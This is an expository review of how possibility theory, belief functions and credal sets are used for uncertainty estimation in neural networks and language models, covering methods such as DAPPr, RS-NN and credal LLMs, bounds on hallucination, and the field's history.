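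Suppose three settings have possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The first gives this patient a 90% chance of flu, and the other two give her 60%. The 90% prediction then has possibility 1, and the 60% prediction has possibility 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and 0.3. A Bayesian would instead add up the weights of all the settings that predict 60%, which for a real network means an integral over millions of dimensions.

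Finding the maximum over all those settings is also too hard, so Ni and colleagues assume the network is large enough to change its prediction for one training patient without fitting the others any worse. Then only that patient's label matters, and the possibility of a prediction is the probability it gives to the patient's actual disease. If she has flu, a prediction of 90% flu has possibility 0.9.

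This shortcut ignores the number of similar patients. If 100 patients with identical X-rays all had flu, the exact calculation would give the 90% prediction a possibility of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, while the shortcut gives 0.9 for each patient. Ni and colleagues discuss identical inputs with conflicting labels, a case they call rare, but the same thing happens when the labels agree.

The network's output is a possibility function with the shape of a Dirichlet distribution, rescaled so that its peak is 1. For K classes with parameters α₁ to α_K and total α₀, a prediction p has the possibility

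α₀^α₀ × the product over k of (pₖ/αₖ)^αₖ

With parameters of 5, 3 and 2 for flu, cold and pneumonia, the peak is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an even split has a possibility of 0.50. With 50, 30 and 20, the peak is the same, but the possibility of an even split drops to 0.001. Ni and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by K/α₀, which has the same form as the u of an evidential network. It is 0.3 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

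For each training patient, DAPPr finds the prediction at which the network's function most exceeds the target and lowers the function there. If the patient has flu and the parameters are 5, 3 and 2, that prediction is (4/9, 3/9, 2/9), where the network's function is 0.94 and the target is 0.44. DAPPr also adds a regulariser to the loss, equal to λ times the squared parameters of the wrong diseases.

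We can repeat the check from the evidential networks by asking what this loss favours for patients with identical X-rays, if the network can fit each group separately. When every patient has flu, K/α₀ approaches 0, even if there is only one patient. When half have flu and half have colds, K/α₀ settles at about 0.31 with λ = 0.005 and 0.12 with λ = 0.0002, however many patients there are. Ni and colleagues report good results with both values of λ. In theory, then, DAPPr has the weakness they criticise in evidential learning.

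Their experiment is more favourable. When they trained on growing portions of CIFAR-100, DAPPr's average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily, while an evidential network's sometimes rose. With more training data, new images are more likely to resemble something the network has already learned to classify, so average uncertainty can fall even though the loss doesn't measure the number of training records.

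### What possibilistic variational inference adds

DAPPr measures the gap between two possibility functions with a divergence from Singh and colleagues' work on possibilistic variational inference, first released in November 2025. Ordinary variational inference replaces a Bayesian posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family. Singh and colleagues prove a version of its central formula with maxima in place of integrals. For possibility functions g and f, the divergence is

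D(g, f) = the largest value of log(g/f)

The divergence is zero whenever g is nowhere above f, so it can be zero for two different functions. In the earlier clinic example, flu had a possibility of 0.25, a cold 1 and pneumonia 0.2 after a positive test. An approximation of (0.01, 1, 0.01) has a divergence of zero from that result, although it almost rules out flu and pneumonia. If we swap g and f, this approximation does badly, and (1, 1, 1) has a divergence of zero.

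There are therefore two ways to approximate a posterior, one that tends to understate possibilities and another that tends to overstate them. Only the exact posterior is optimal for both. Singh and colleagues think overstating fits better with the usual statistical preference for pessimistic estimates. But DAPPr minimises the divergence in the direction that understates, so its loss doesn't penalise a function for being too narrow.

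They also derive CBOpt, a family of training algorithms that, unlike DAPPr, maintain a possibility function over the network's weights. They report competitive results in classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Keeping every plausible network

Relative likelihood can also produce credal sets directly. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) calls a network plausible if its likelihood is at least α times that of the best network. The credal set for a patient contains the predictions of all plausible networks. In the paper's example, a fair coin lands heads 6 times in 10, so the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so it is excluded when α is 0.9 and included when α is 0.8.

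Löhr and colleagues train the best network they can, then train an ensemble and stop each member early, when its likelihood reaches a chosen fraction of the best network's. Networks that start from ordinary random weights all predict close to an even split, and this agreement looks like certainty before training has begun. Löhr and colleagues instead initialize each member so that it assigns almost all probability to a different class. Their credal set at first covers every distribution and shrinks as the members learn, so this method does start from ignorance. However, it requires training a whole ensemble, which RS-NN and DAPPr avoid.

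They also test the intervals on data that supply a distribution of labels for each example, measuring how often the credal set contains the true distribution (coverage) and how narrow its intervals are (efficiency). They report better uncertainty representation than earlier credal methods without a loss of accuracy. The threshold α is still not a confidence level, because Martin's warning about raw relative likelihoods in models with many parameters also applies to these networks.

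### The same tests for both methods

Ni and colleagues didn't invent RS-NN, but they reran it as a baseline and had a rival method to promote. They used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and two collections of similar-looking classes, one of bird species and one of dog breeds. Detection scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sets of unfamiliar images.

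| | Ordinary network | RS-NN | DAPPr | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, accuracy | 58.3% | 55.5% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| TinyImageNet, detection | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Birds, accuracy | 47.2% | 46.2% | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Birds, detection | 62.4 | 63.9 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| Dogs, accuracy | 56.4% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 61.1% |
| Dogs, detection | 80.9 | 80.9 | 85.5 | 86.1 |

In Ni and colleagues' tests, RS-NN has almost no advantage over the ordinary network, and on TinyImageNet it does worse. They may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did, and they scored it by entropy without reporting its interval widths. But its lead in the original paper doesn't seem to carry over easily to new datasets.

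DAPPr improves on the ordinary network nearly everywhere with about the same amount of computation. It clearly beats the ensemble on birds, but the ensemble is far more accurate on TinyImageNet, and the other gaps between them are small. On CIFAR-10, DAPPr is better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar images (91.7 against 86.9) but less accurate (92.0% against 93.8%). On CIFAR-100, a recent evidential method with a more flexible distribution beats DAPPr at detecting both sets of unfamiliar images.

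The largest gain was with Mistral-7B, a language model fine-tuned on science questions. DAPPr recognised questions from a different test with an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.533 for ordinary fine-tuning. An evidential method reached 0.943, so most of that gain didn't require possibility theory.

### Is the representation responsible?

A new method usually changes several things at once. RS-NN adds sets of classes, but it also replaces softmax with separate scores, takes information from a second trained network, and changes the loss. Researchers can separate these effects with ablations, which are experiments that remove one component and leave the rest unchanged.

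The most informative ablation of RS-NN uses K = 0, which removes the sets but keeps the separate scores. Manchingal and colleagues found that using a small number of sets gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than using none. They reported only accuracy for this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the sets help to detect unfamiliar images, which is the main reason to use them.

Their other comparisons on CIFAR-10 complicate the case for belief functions:

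| Version of RS-NN | Accuracy | Detecting house numbers | Detecting scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen sets | 93.5% | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| All subsets | 92.7% | 0.934 | 0.958 |
| Sets chosen with UMAP instead of t-SNE | 93.0% | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| Masses forced to be valid | 92.5% | not reported | not reported |

The version with all subsets did not do best, as we might expect it to if the gain came from the expressive power of belief functions. Manchingal and colleagues suggest that so many outputs make training harder. Replacing t-SNE with UMAP, a similar way to compress features, changed detection by about as much as RS-NN's lead over the ensemble on house numbers. The version with all subsets was still much better at recognising scenery than the ordinary network, which scored 0.878, so something in the method helps there.

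The accuracy gain also depends on the underlying network. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, RS-NN reached 94.42% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network reached 94.38%. With a vision transformer, the ordinary version was slightly more accurate.

RS-NN's detection scores come from the entropy of its pignistic probabilities, and entropy can also be computed from an ordinary probability distribution. The widths tend to be larger for unfamiliar images. They averaged 0.007 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.26 for unfamiliar images of house numbers and 0.59 for scenery. The difference was much smaller between ImageNet, at 0.24, and the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-O, at 0.27. Manchingal and colleagues don't report how well the width alone detects unfamiliar images. They also don't compare their chosen sets with 20 random ones, which would show whether the overlap calculation matters.

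For DAPPr, the key ablation removes the regulariser:

| | Ordinary network | DAPPr without regulariser | DAPPr with the evidential regulariser | Full DAPPr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, accuracy | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.8% | 56.0% |
| Birds, detection | 62.4 | 53.7 | 61.5 | 72.2 |
| Dogs, accuracy | 56.4% | 58.1% | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| Dogs, detection | 80.9 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

Without the regulariser, networks trained with the loss derived from possibility theory are slightly more accurate than ordinarily trained networks but clearly worse at detection. The whole improvement in detection therefore depends on the regulariser, which penalises the squares of the wrong classes' parameters. Ni and colleagues justify this penalty by the principle that plausibility shouldn't exceed what the evidence supports, but they don't derive its squared form from their theory.

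They reply that the penalty works only within their framework, because adding it to an evidential network reduced accuracy to about 1%. That shows the penalty is incompatible with one other loss at the settings they tried. A more useful experiment would add a similar penalty on wrong-class scores to an ordinary softmax network and tune it just as carefully. If that network detected unfamiliar images as well as DAPPr does, developers could get the same benefit without the possibility function.

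## What do these methods add to language models?

A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no short list of possible answers like the clinic's. It sometimes produces plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In a test from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

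Estimators of unseen outcomes help explain such errors. Belief functions and credal sets instead help a system detect when it should not answer.

### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text of a large collection of documents. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for some kinds of fact, the hallucination rate after this stage must be close to the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, or higher. That estimate is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

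- Documents are independent draws from one source, and each states at most one fact. None contains an error.
- The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out a missing one from a rule. What someone ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, but whether 572 is less than 120,523 is not.
- The training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
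- The model is calibrated. If we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is as common in real text as the model predicts.

If 20% of new documents state a fact that is absent from the training data, a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability, because that is how often they occur in real text. But the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

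*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions. Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of new questions from the same source will then concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A model that guesses these birthdays at random among 365 dates will get nearly all of them wrong, so its overall error rate will be just under 20% even if it answers every other question correctly. The theorem guarantees, with 99% probability, that a calibrated model's error rate is at least 18.9%. With only a million statements, this minimum drops to 7.7% because the margin for chance is larger.

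The newer proof compares generating answers with recognising them. It uses a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random errors. We can use a language model to take this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a threshold, here 1/364. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates for an unfamiliar person, each date gets 1/365, so all of them are rejected, including the true one. True statements about unfamiliar people make up half of 20%, or 10%, of the test. By the theorem, the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate on the test, which again gives 20%.

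A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for imitating people, who usually give the date when they write about somebody's birthday. Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished system, however. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise answered "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. Developers can also give up some calibration in later training. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

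The bound doesn't explain every well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears many times in training data, so missing data doesn't explain why models invent references. Other errors come from a model's design. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before answering, counts letters reliably.

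### Does giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can hallucinate even if it isn't calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, only new statements can be false, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They prove that the reverse is almost always true under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about unseen statements.

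Suppose there are a million unseen statements, of which at most 1,000 are true. Nothing in the data favours one over another, so any new statement the model produces has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If the model produces new statements 30% of the time, then with 95% probability at least 29.4% of its output is false.

Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so more data help only if they make the model produce fewer new statements. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, the error term grows with the amount of data until the bound guarantees nothing, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is distributed among unseen statements. Someone could read this as a sign that enough data would end hallucination.

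Under the weaker assumptions, converting the result back into missing mass gives a much weaker bound, because the conversion divides the missing mass by one more than the largest possible number of true statements. With 1,000 true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 0.02%. The bound in terms of innovation is therefore much more informative.

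The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also fits poorly with what people want from a language model. Correct answers to new sums and valid new proofs are both innovations. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A new sentence counted as a hallucination if a judge thought it could not be a review. For both human and AI judges, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate. But new text from such simple models is often gibberish, so the experiment is weak evidence about modern systems. Das and Srivastava consider it unclear whether the pattern extends to modern systems.

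### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage it. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale that may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with errors.

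Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with abstention worth t, on a different scale.

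Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Confidence target | Points lost per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.

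Researchers had penalized wrong answers before, mostly in special hallucination tests and without telling the model the penalty. The paper argues for stating the target in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it and no developer can complain of an unfair hidden threshold. It also argues for including the target in the main benchmarks, because a developer has little reason to improve a score on a separate hallucination test if doing so lowers all the others.

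The argument about incentives is convincing and relies only on ordinary probability. But the paper contains no experiment showing that models trained with confidence targets hallucinate less. The scheme also works only if a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong date will give that date under every target in the table.

### Counting what a model has not yet said

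The missing-mass argument treats the training data as the sample. We can also treat a model's own answers as a sample and estimate what further answers would contain. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They then checked the names against reference databases, merged duplicates, and applied the smoothed estimator studied by Orlitsky and colleagues.

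| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named appeared rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data.

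Other rows suggest that the totals don't measure how much a model knows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far more capable than Mistral 7B, yet its estimated total is about a sixth as large. The difference is more likely to arise because some models vary their answers less. When Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 1,000 times to invent a dream job, they counted only seven distinct answers. The estimates therefore seem to measure how many different answers a model would give to one prompt, which is a lower limit on how many it could give with better prompts.

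The totals in the table also depend on a very long forecast, to 100 times as many answers. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data, and its predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that no method works for every population when the forecast goes beyond a multiple of log n times the sample size, n. For the 600,000 theorem requests, log n is about 13.

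Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates level off at around 80. This levelling off is not evidence that the model has run out of theorems, because the formula itself forces it. The formula uses only the counts of items seen up to k times, with k between 6 and 10. For k = 8, the weight on items seen once is 7.57 at a factor of 80 and 7.65 at a factor of 100, and it can never exceed 8.

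### Meanings that a sample has missed

A related problem affects semantic entropy, a popular way to detect hallucinations. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the entropy is high and the system can decline to answer.

A small sample can make this entropy too low. Ten different dates give 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples, but if the model is equally likely to give any of 365 dates, the true value is 8.5 bits. Each date in the sample appears only once, so Good-Turing puts the chance that the next answer is new at 1, a clear sign that the sample has missed most of the meanings.

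Lucas McCabe and colleagues proposed a correction in September 2025. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) says the method estimates the total number of meanings and adjusts the entropy for those the sample missed. This should be most useful when each extra sample takes a lot of computation. It can't help when a model gives the same wrong date ten times, because those answers show no sign of a missing meaning.

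### Predicting belief over sets of tokens

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) change the model itself. They extend the random-set classifier to language by treating each possible next token as a class. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, which can form about 2³²⁰⁰⁰ sets, too many to give each one an output. They therefore cluster tokens with similar internal representations into 8,000 sets, so the model has 40,000 outputs, one for each token and each set.

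The sentence "Joe likes to play ___" illustrates the aim. A belief of 0.5 each in "baseball" and "basketball" would mean both are equally good continuations. A belief of 1 in the pair and 0 in each word would mean that one of them is right but the model has no evidence about which.

But the training method doesn't teach the model this difference. It uses the same kind of labels and loss as the random-set classifier, so a perfectly trained model would again output ordinary probabilities.

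Mubashar and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. They scored each CoQA answer by its similarity to the reference answer, with a maximum score of 1.

| Base model | OpenBookQA accuracy, ordinary | OpenBookQA accuracy, random-set | CoQA similarity, ordinary | CoQA similarity, random-set |
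|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.2% | 89.6% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.6% | 93.0% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 | 87.6% | 91.8% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random-set version does better in every row, although Mistral's gain on OpenBookQA is seven of the 500 test questions. As with the image classifier, some of the improvement could come from the change of loss function.

To test for hallucination, Mubashar and colleagues swapped in questions that didn't match the passage, or random answer options. On CoQA, the average width of the random-set model's probability interval rose from 0.13 to 0.28, and the ordinary model's entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.90. Relative to how much the scores vary between questions, interval width separated the original and altered questions slightly better than entropy did on CoQA and slightly worse on OpenBookQA, where the width was nearly always close to 0. They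 didn't compare their model with semantic entropy or any other specialised method, and they didn't test a rule for abstaining. Their results are therefore better evidence for higher accuracy than for a better measure of ignorance.

### Several fine-tuned models and one decision

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin instead get their intervals from disagreement between models. They train five adapters for one base model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter uses different settings and a different random resample of the training data. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system then uses interval dominance to rule out answers. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it returns all the remaining answers.

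The method works directly on multiple-choice questions but has trouble with free text. In one example, a passage about Diwali ends with a mention of special holiday meals, and the question is what people make for the event. The probability of starting with "special" ranges from 0.029 to 0.938 across the adapters, mostly because some give more probability to the capitalised "Special". Four first tokens remain as candidates, so the system can't choose one, even though the adapters agree on the answer.

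Manchingal and colleagues therefore also apply the rule to meanings:

1. The system writes out the answers that the adapters consider plausible, and records each adapter's probability for each one.
2. It asks every adapter whether pairs of answers mean the same thing, and groups them only if all five agree.
3. For each adapter, it adds up the probability of each group. The probability of answers it never wrote out is the unexplored mass, which it adds to every group's upper limit.
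4. It commits if one group dominates all others and that group's lower probability is at least as large as the unexplored mass.

In the Diwali example, all the answers fall into one group with a lower probability of 0.776. The unexplored mass is therefore at most 0.224, so the system commits to that answer, which is correct. The unexplored mass works like mass on the whole frame, since it might belong to any answer. The model supplies the probability of everything the system has written out, so the unexplored mass doesn't have to be inferred from rare answers, as it does with the Good-Turing estimate.

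The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right on 89% to 98% of those questions. On CoQA, it committed on only 31% to 48% of questions and was right on more than 90% of those. When the researchers replaced the passage with the wrong one, it committed on 4% to 8%.

### Where does the improvement come from?

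The most useful comparison is with simply averaging the probabilities from the same five adapters. The table gives results for Gemma. Accuracy is for the 80% of questions on which each method is most confident, and the detection scores are AUROC values for recognising that the passage is wrong. Mutual information is a standard measure of how much the adapters disagree.

| Method | CoQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, accuracy | CoQA, detection | TriviaQA, detection |
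|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 79.5% | 71.0% | 0.739 | 0.568 |
| Base model, semantic entropy | 77.5% | 72.5% | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| Averaged adapters, entropy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 0.830 | 0.683 |
| Averaged adapters, mutual information | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| Credal method | 85.0% | 91.5% | 0.873 | 0.882 |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions supplied here with a relevant passage, the credal method is 19 points more accurate than semantic entropy. But the researchers ran semantic entropy on the base model, without fine-tuning, and averaging the adapters did slightly better than the credal method. Most of the 19 points therefore come from training and combining the adapters. A fairer test of semantic entropy would sample its answers from the adapters too.

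The evidence for the credal method is stronger for detecting wrong passages, where it has a large lead on TriviaQA. But mutual information did better with Qwen and semantic entropy did slightly better with Llama on TriviaQA.

Manchingal and colleagues emphasise that their rule, unlike entropy, doesn't require the user to choose a threshold. This is convenient, but developers still influence how cautious the system is through their choice of adapters, because adding one can only widen the intervals for a fixed list of answers. For users who also want the winning answer to be probable enough, the researchers offer the worst-case rule, under which the system answers only if the lower probability reaches κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the penalty for an error. With κ = 3 this is the 0.75 confidence target, and the Diwali answer passes. With κ = 9 the target is 0.9, and the system abstains.

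The five adapters share one base model, so they can all make the same error and produce a narrow interval around a wrong answer. Running them takes about five times as much computation as running one model. The researchers tested only short answers, and they don't guarantee how often the intervals will be right.

### Conflict as a warning sign

Researchers have also proposed using belief-function conflict to detect hallucinations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Suppose some visual features give "cat" a mass of 0.6 and others give "dog" 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 in each case on {cat, dog}. The conflict under Dempster's rule is 0.36, and the pignistic probabilities are 1/2 each. A model with no evidence about the animal would also have pignistic probabilities of 1/2, but no conflict. Entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the conflict can show whether evidence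 is contradictory or missing.

That is an advantage in principle. But as in the clinic, sources can agree on a wrong answer, and many small doubts can add up to high conflict around a right one. Because a neural network combines many features, conflict is worth using only if it predicts errors better than entropy does on the same questions.

### Are the results relevant to frontier models?

The credal method is worth trying for someone who already has several fine-tuned versions of a model, because it reuses their outputs and may detect misleading context better than averaging those outputs does. Semantic entropy is easier to apply with a single model, since it needs only repeated answers and a way to compare their meanings. Asking a model to state its confidence is simpler still. Manchingal and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence is often a better guide than token probabilities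 for models trained on human feedback, but neither they nor Mubashar and colleagues tested it, so we don't know whether belief functions or credal sets improve on it.

The largest model in either set of experiments has 9 billion parameters. Both methods require fine-tuning and access to token probabilities, so companies could apply them to their own frontier models, but outside researchers usually can't. Li and colleagues tested commercial systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer models have long since surpassed these. The singleton bound applies to calibrated models of any size, but calculating it for a particular model requires that model's training data, which commercial developers rarely release.

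## Why has mainstream machine learning made little use of them?

Possibility theory is decades old, but Ni and colleagues, who used it to build DAPPr, describe it as "largely unexplored in deep learning". They cite a few exceptions, including work on control problems and ensembles. They also had a reason to emphasize the gap, because their paper offers to fill it. A count of papers at the main machine learning conferences would be better evidence than one team's impression. Without such a count, the case for low uptake has to rest on indirect signs.

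Software is one sign of this limited use. PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to build neural networks, has a module of probability distributions, including the Dirichlet. It has no equivalent for mass functions or possibility distributions, so anyone who wants those has to write them or find an add-on. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, cites two add-ons: Bayesian-Torch, which supplies layers for Bayesian neural networks, and Torch-Uncertainty, a general framework for measuring uncertainty.

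Specialists in uncertainty know the alternatives. *probly* also cites papers on credal sets and evidential deep learning. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) lists both in the same table as Bayesian methods, ensembles and conformal prediction. Ni and colleagues call evidential deep learning a leading approach among networks that predict distributions over predictions. "Little use" is therefore a fair description of possibility theory and of belief functions that put mass on arbitrary sets, but not of evidential networks, which use terms from belief function theory.

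### Good-Turing was once a standard tool

The Good-Turing estimate had a different history. Before neural networks, most language models were n-gram models, built by counting word sequences in a body of text. Raw counts give zero probability to any word pair missing from the text, so a speech recogniser relying on them would reject every sentence containing such a pair.

In 1987 Slava Katz, a researcher at IBM, used Good-Turing estimation to lower the counts of rare word sequences. His method, which speech researchers used widely, shared the freed probability among unseen sequences, giving more to those that ended in common words. In the 1990s Stanley Chen and Joshua Goodman compared many such methods and got their best results from versions of Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed amount from each count.

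Neural language models then removed most of the need for either method. Softmax gives every token some probability, and the models break rare words into familiar pieces, so they can represent nearly every word. Researchers stopped using Good-Turing for language modeling because they no longer needed it, not because its logic was flawed, and it has since returned in the theory of hallucination.

Belief functions and possibility theory never became standard in machine learning. Belief functions came closest in the 1980s, when artificial intelligence programs mostly used hand-written rules.

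### How belief functions reached AI

Shafer recalls that in the 1970s only one person besides Dempster and himself published a journal article on belief functions. In August 1981, three teams of Californian researchers each presented a paper recommending his book at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vancouver. All three teams had heard of it from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who had toured the Californian laboratories in 1980 looking for a job.

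The timing was good for belief functions because companies and governments were funding expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and their builders needed numbers for rules that held only some of the time. According to Saffiotti, an early complaint against Bayesian methods was that they needed many prior and conditional probabilities that were hard or impossible to get. With a belief function, an expert who lacked those probabilities could leave mass uncommitted. Shafer thinks engineers also liked his book because its mathematics was elementary and it left them obvious work to do.

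Gordon and Shortliffe's work on MYCIN is the best-known medical example, but it went less far than its reputation suggests. They had not implemented Dempster-Shafer theory in MYCIN, though they judged the system well suited to it because its hypotheses excluded each other and its evidence took simple forms. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) mentions two working systems that others built, one from 2001 for valuing property and one from 2018 for detecting strokes. By then most AI researchers had moved on to other methods.

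### Bayesian networks and the arrival of data

The main rival was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts directly influence which others. Parsons and Hunter's *A Review of Uncertainty Handling Formalisms* gives an example for diagnosing a car, with seven true-or-false variables such as whether the battery is old, the alternator works and the lights work. A full probability distribution over them needs 127 numbers, but the network needs only 14 because it assumes, for example, that the lights depend on the alternator only through the battery.

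Judea Pearl and others found fast ways to update Bayesian networks, and software such as HUGIN made the methods available to system builders. Speed alone doesn't explain why the networks became more widely used than belief functions, because Shafer and Prakash Shenoy developed a similar piece-by-piece method for belief functions and showed that Pearl's was a special case of it.

The pieces can be much larger with belief functions, however. Whether the car's battery works depends on two other variables, so the Bayesian network needs four probabilities for that step. The same three variables have eight combinations of values, and a general belief function could put mass on any of the 255 non-empty sets of those combinations.

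Training data made the difference more important. With enough repair records, a developer can estimate the 14 probabilities by counting, which answers much of the old complaint about missing numbers. She can't estimate masses on sets this way, because a complete record contains the car's actual fault, not a set of possible faults.

This outcome was not obvious at the time. In his *Foreword* to a collection of papers on belief functions, Shafer described fuzzy reasoning as remarkably successful in applications and probability as "less widely useful". By 2016 he reported that Bayesian computation had become the dominant research programme in statistics. He saw a similar shift at the Uncertainty in AI meetings, which had once attracted people with every opinion on the subject.

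### Why Shafer left the subject

Shafer had stopped working on belief functions long before then. In the late 1980s he felt he had said what he had to say and was repeating himself. He turned to probability trees, then causality, and then a theory of probability based on betting games.

He also describes a field that had grown too large and scattered to stay unified. Many newcomers read his book but none of the earlier discussion, so they raised questions that others had already answered or reinvented existing results. In the foreword, he complains that researchers were spread over so many disciplines, meetings and journals that they often didn't know of each other's work. He contributed to the gaps himself, since a paper he wrote in 1982 on making decisions with belief functions didn't appear in print until 2016.

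He left without rejecting the theory, although he gave up his early aim of a mathematics of belief independent of probability. He later decided that Dempster's rule could operate on the underlying probabilities instead. His departure alone is unlikely to explain the theory's low uptake, since most of the research by then was in Europe, where Smets was a leading organiser.

### Does the cost of computing explain it?

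Researchers found faster methods early, so computing time may not fully explain the limited use, even though the number of possible sets doubles with each new answer on the frame. Parsons and Hunter list several of these methods, including Jeffrey Barnett's for evidence about single answers and an exact one by Shafer and Roger Logan for answers arranged in a tree, which takes time proportional to the size of the problem.

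The extra computation and programming are an even weaker explanation in the case of neural networks. An evidential network needs only one output per class, and the random-set network took about a third longer to train than an ordinary one. Ni and colleagues' loss function takes about ten lines of code, and a developer can use it by changing one line of the training program. Many researchers had enough computing power for a modest belief function, since they adopted deep ensembles, which multiply the computation needed to train and run a network by the number of members, often five.

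### Disputed rules and too many names

Zadeh's example of the two doctors gave Dempster's rule a bad reputation, and Shafer admits that many readers found his guidance on when to use the rule insufficient. They saw it as a complicated replacement for Bayes' rule without a clear justification.

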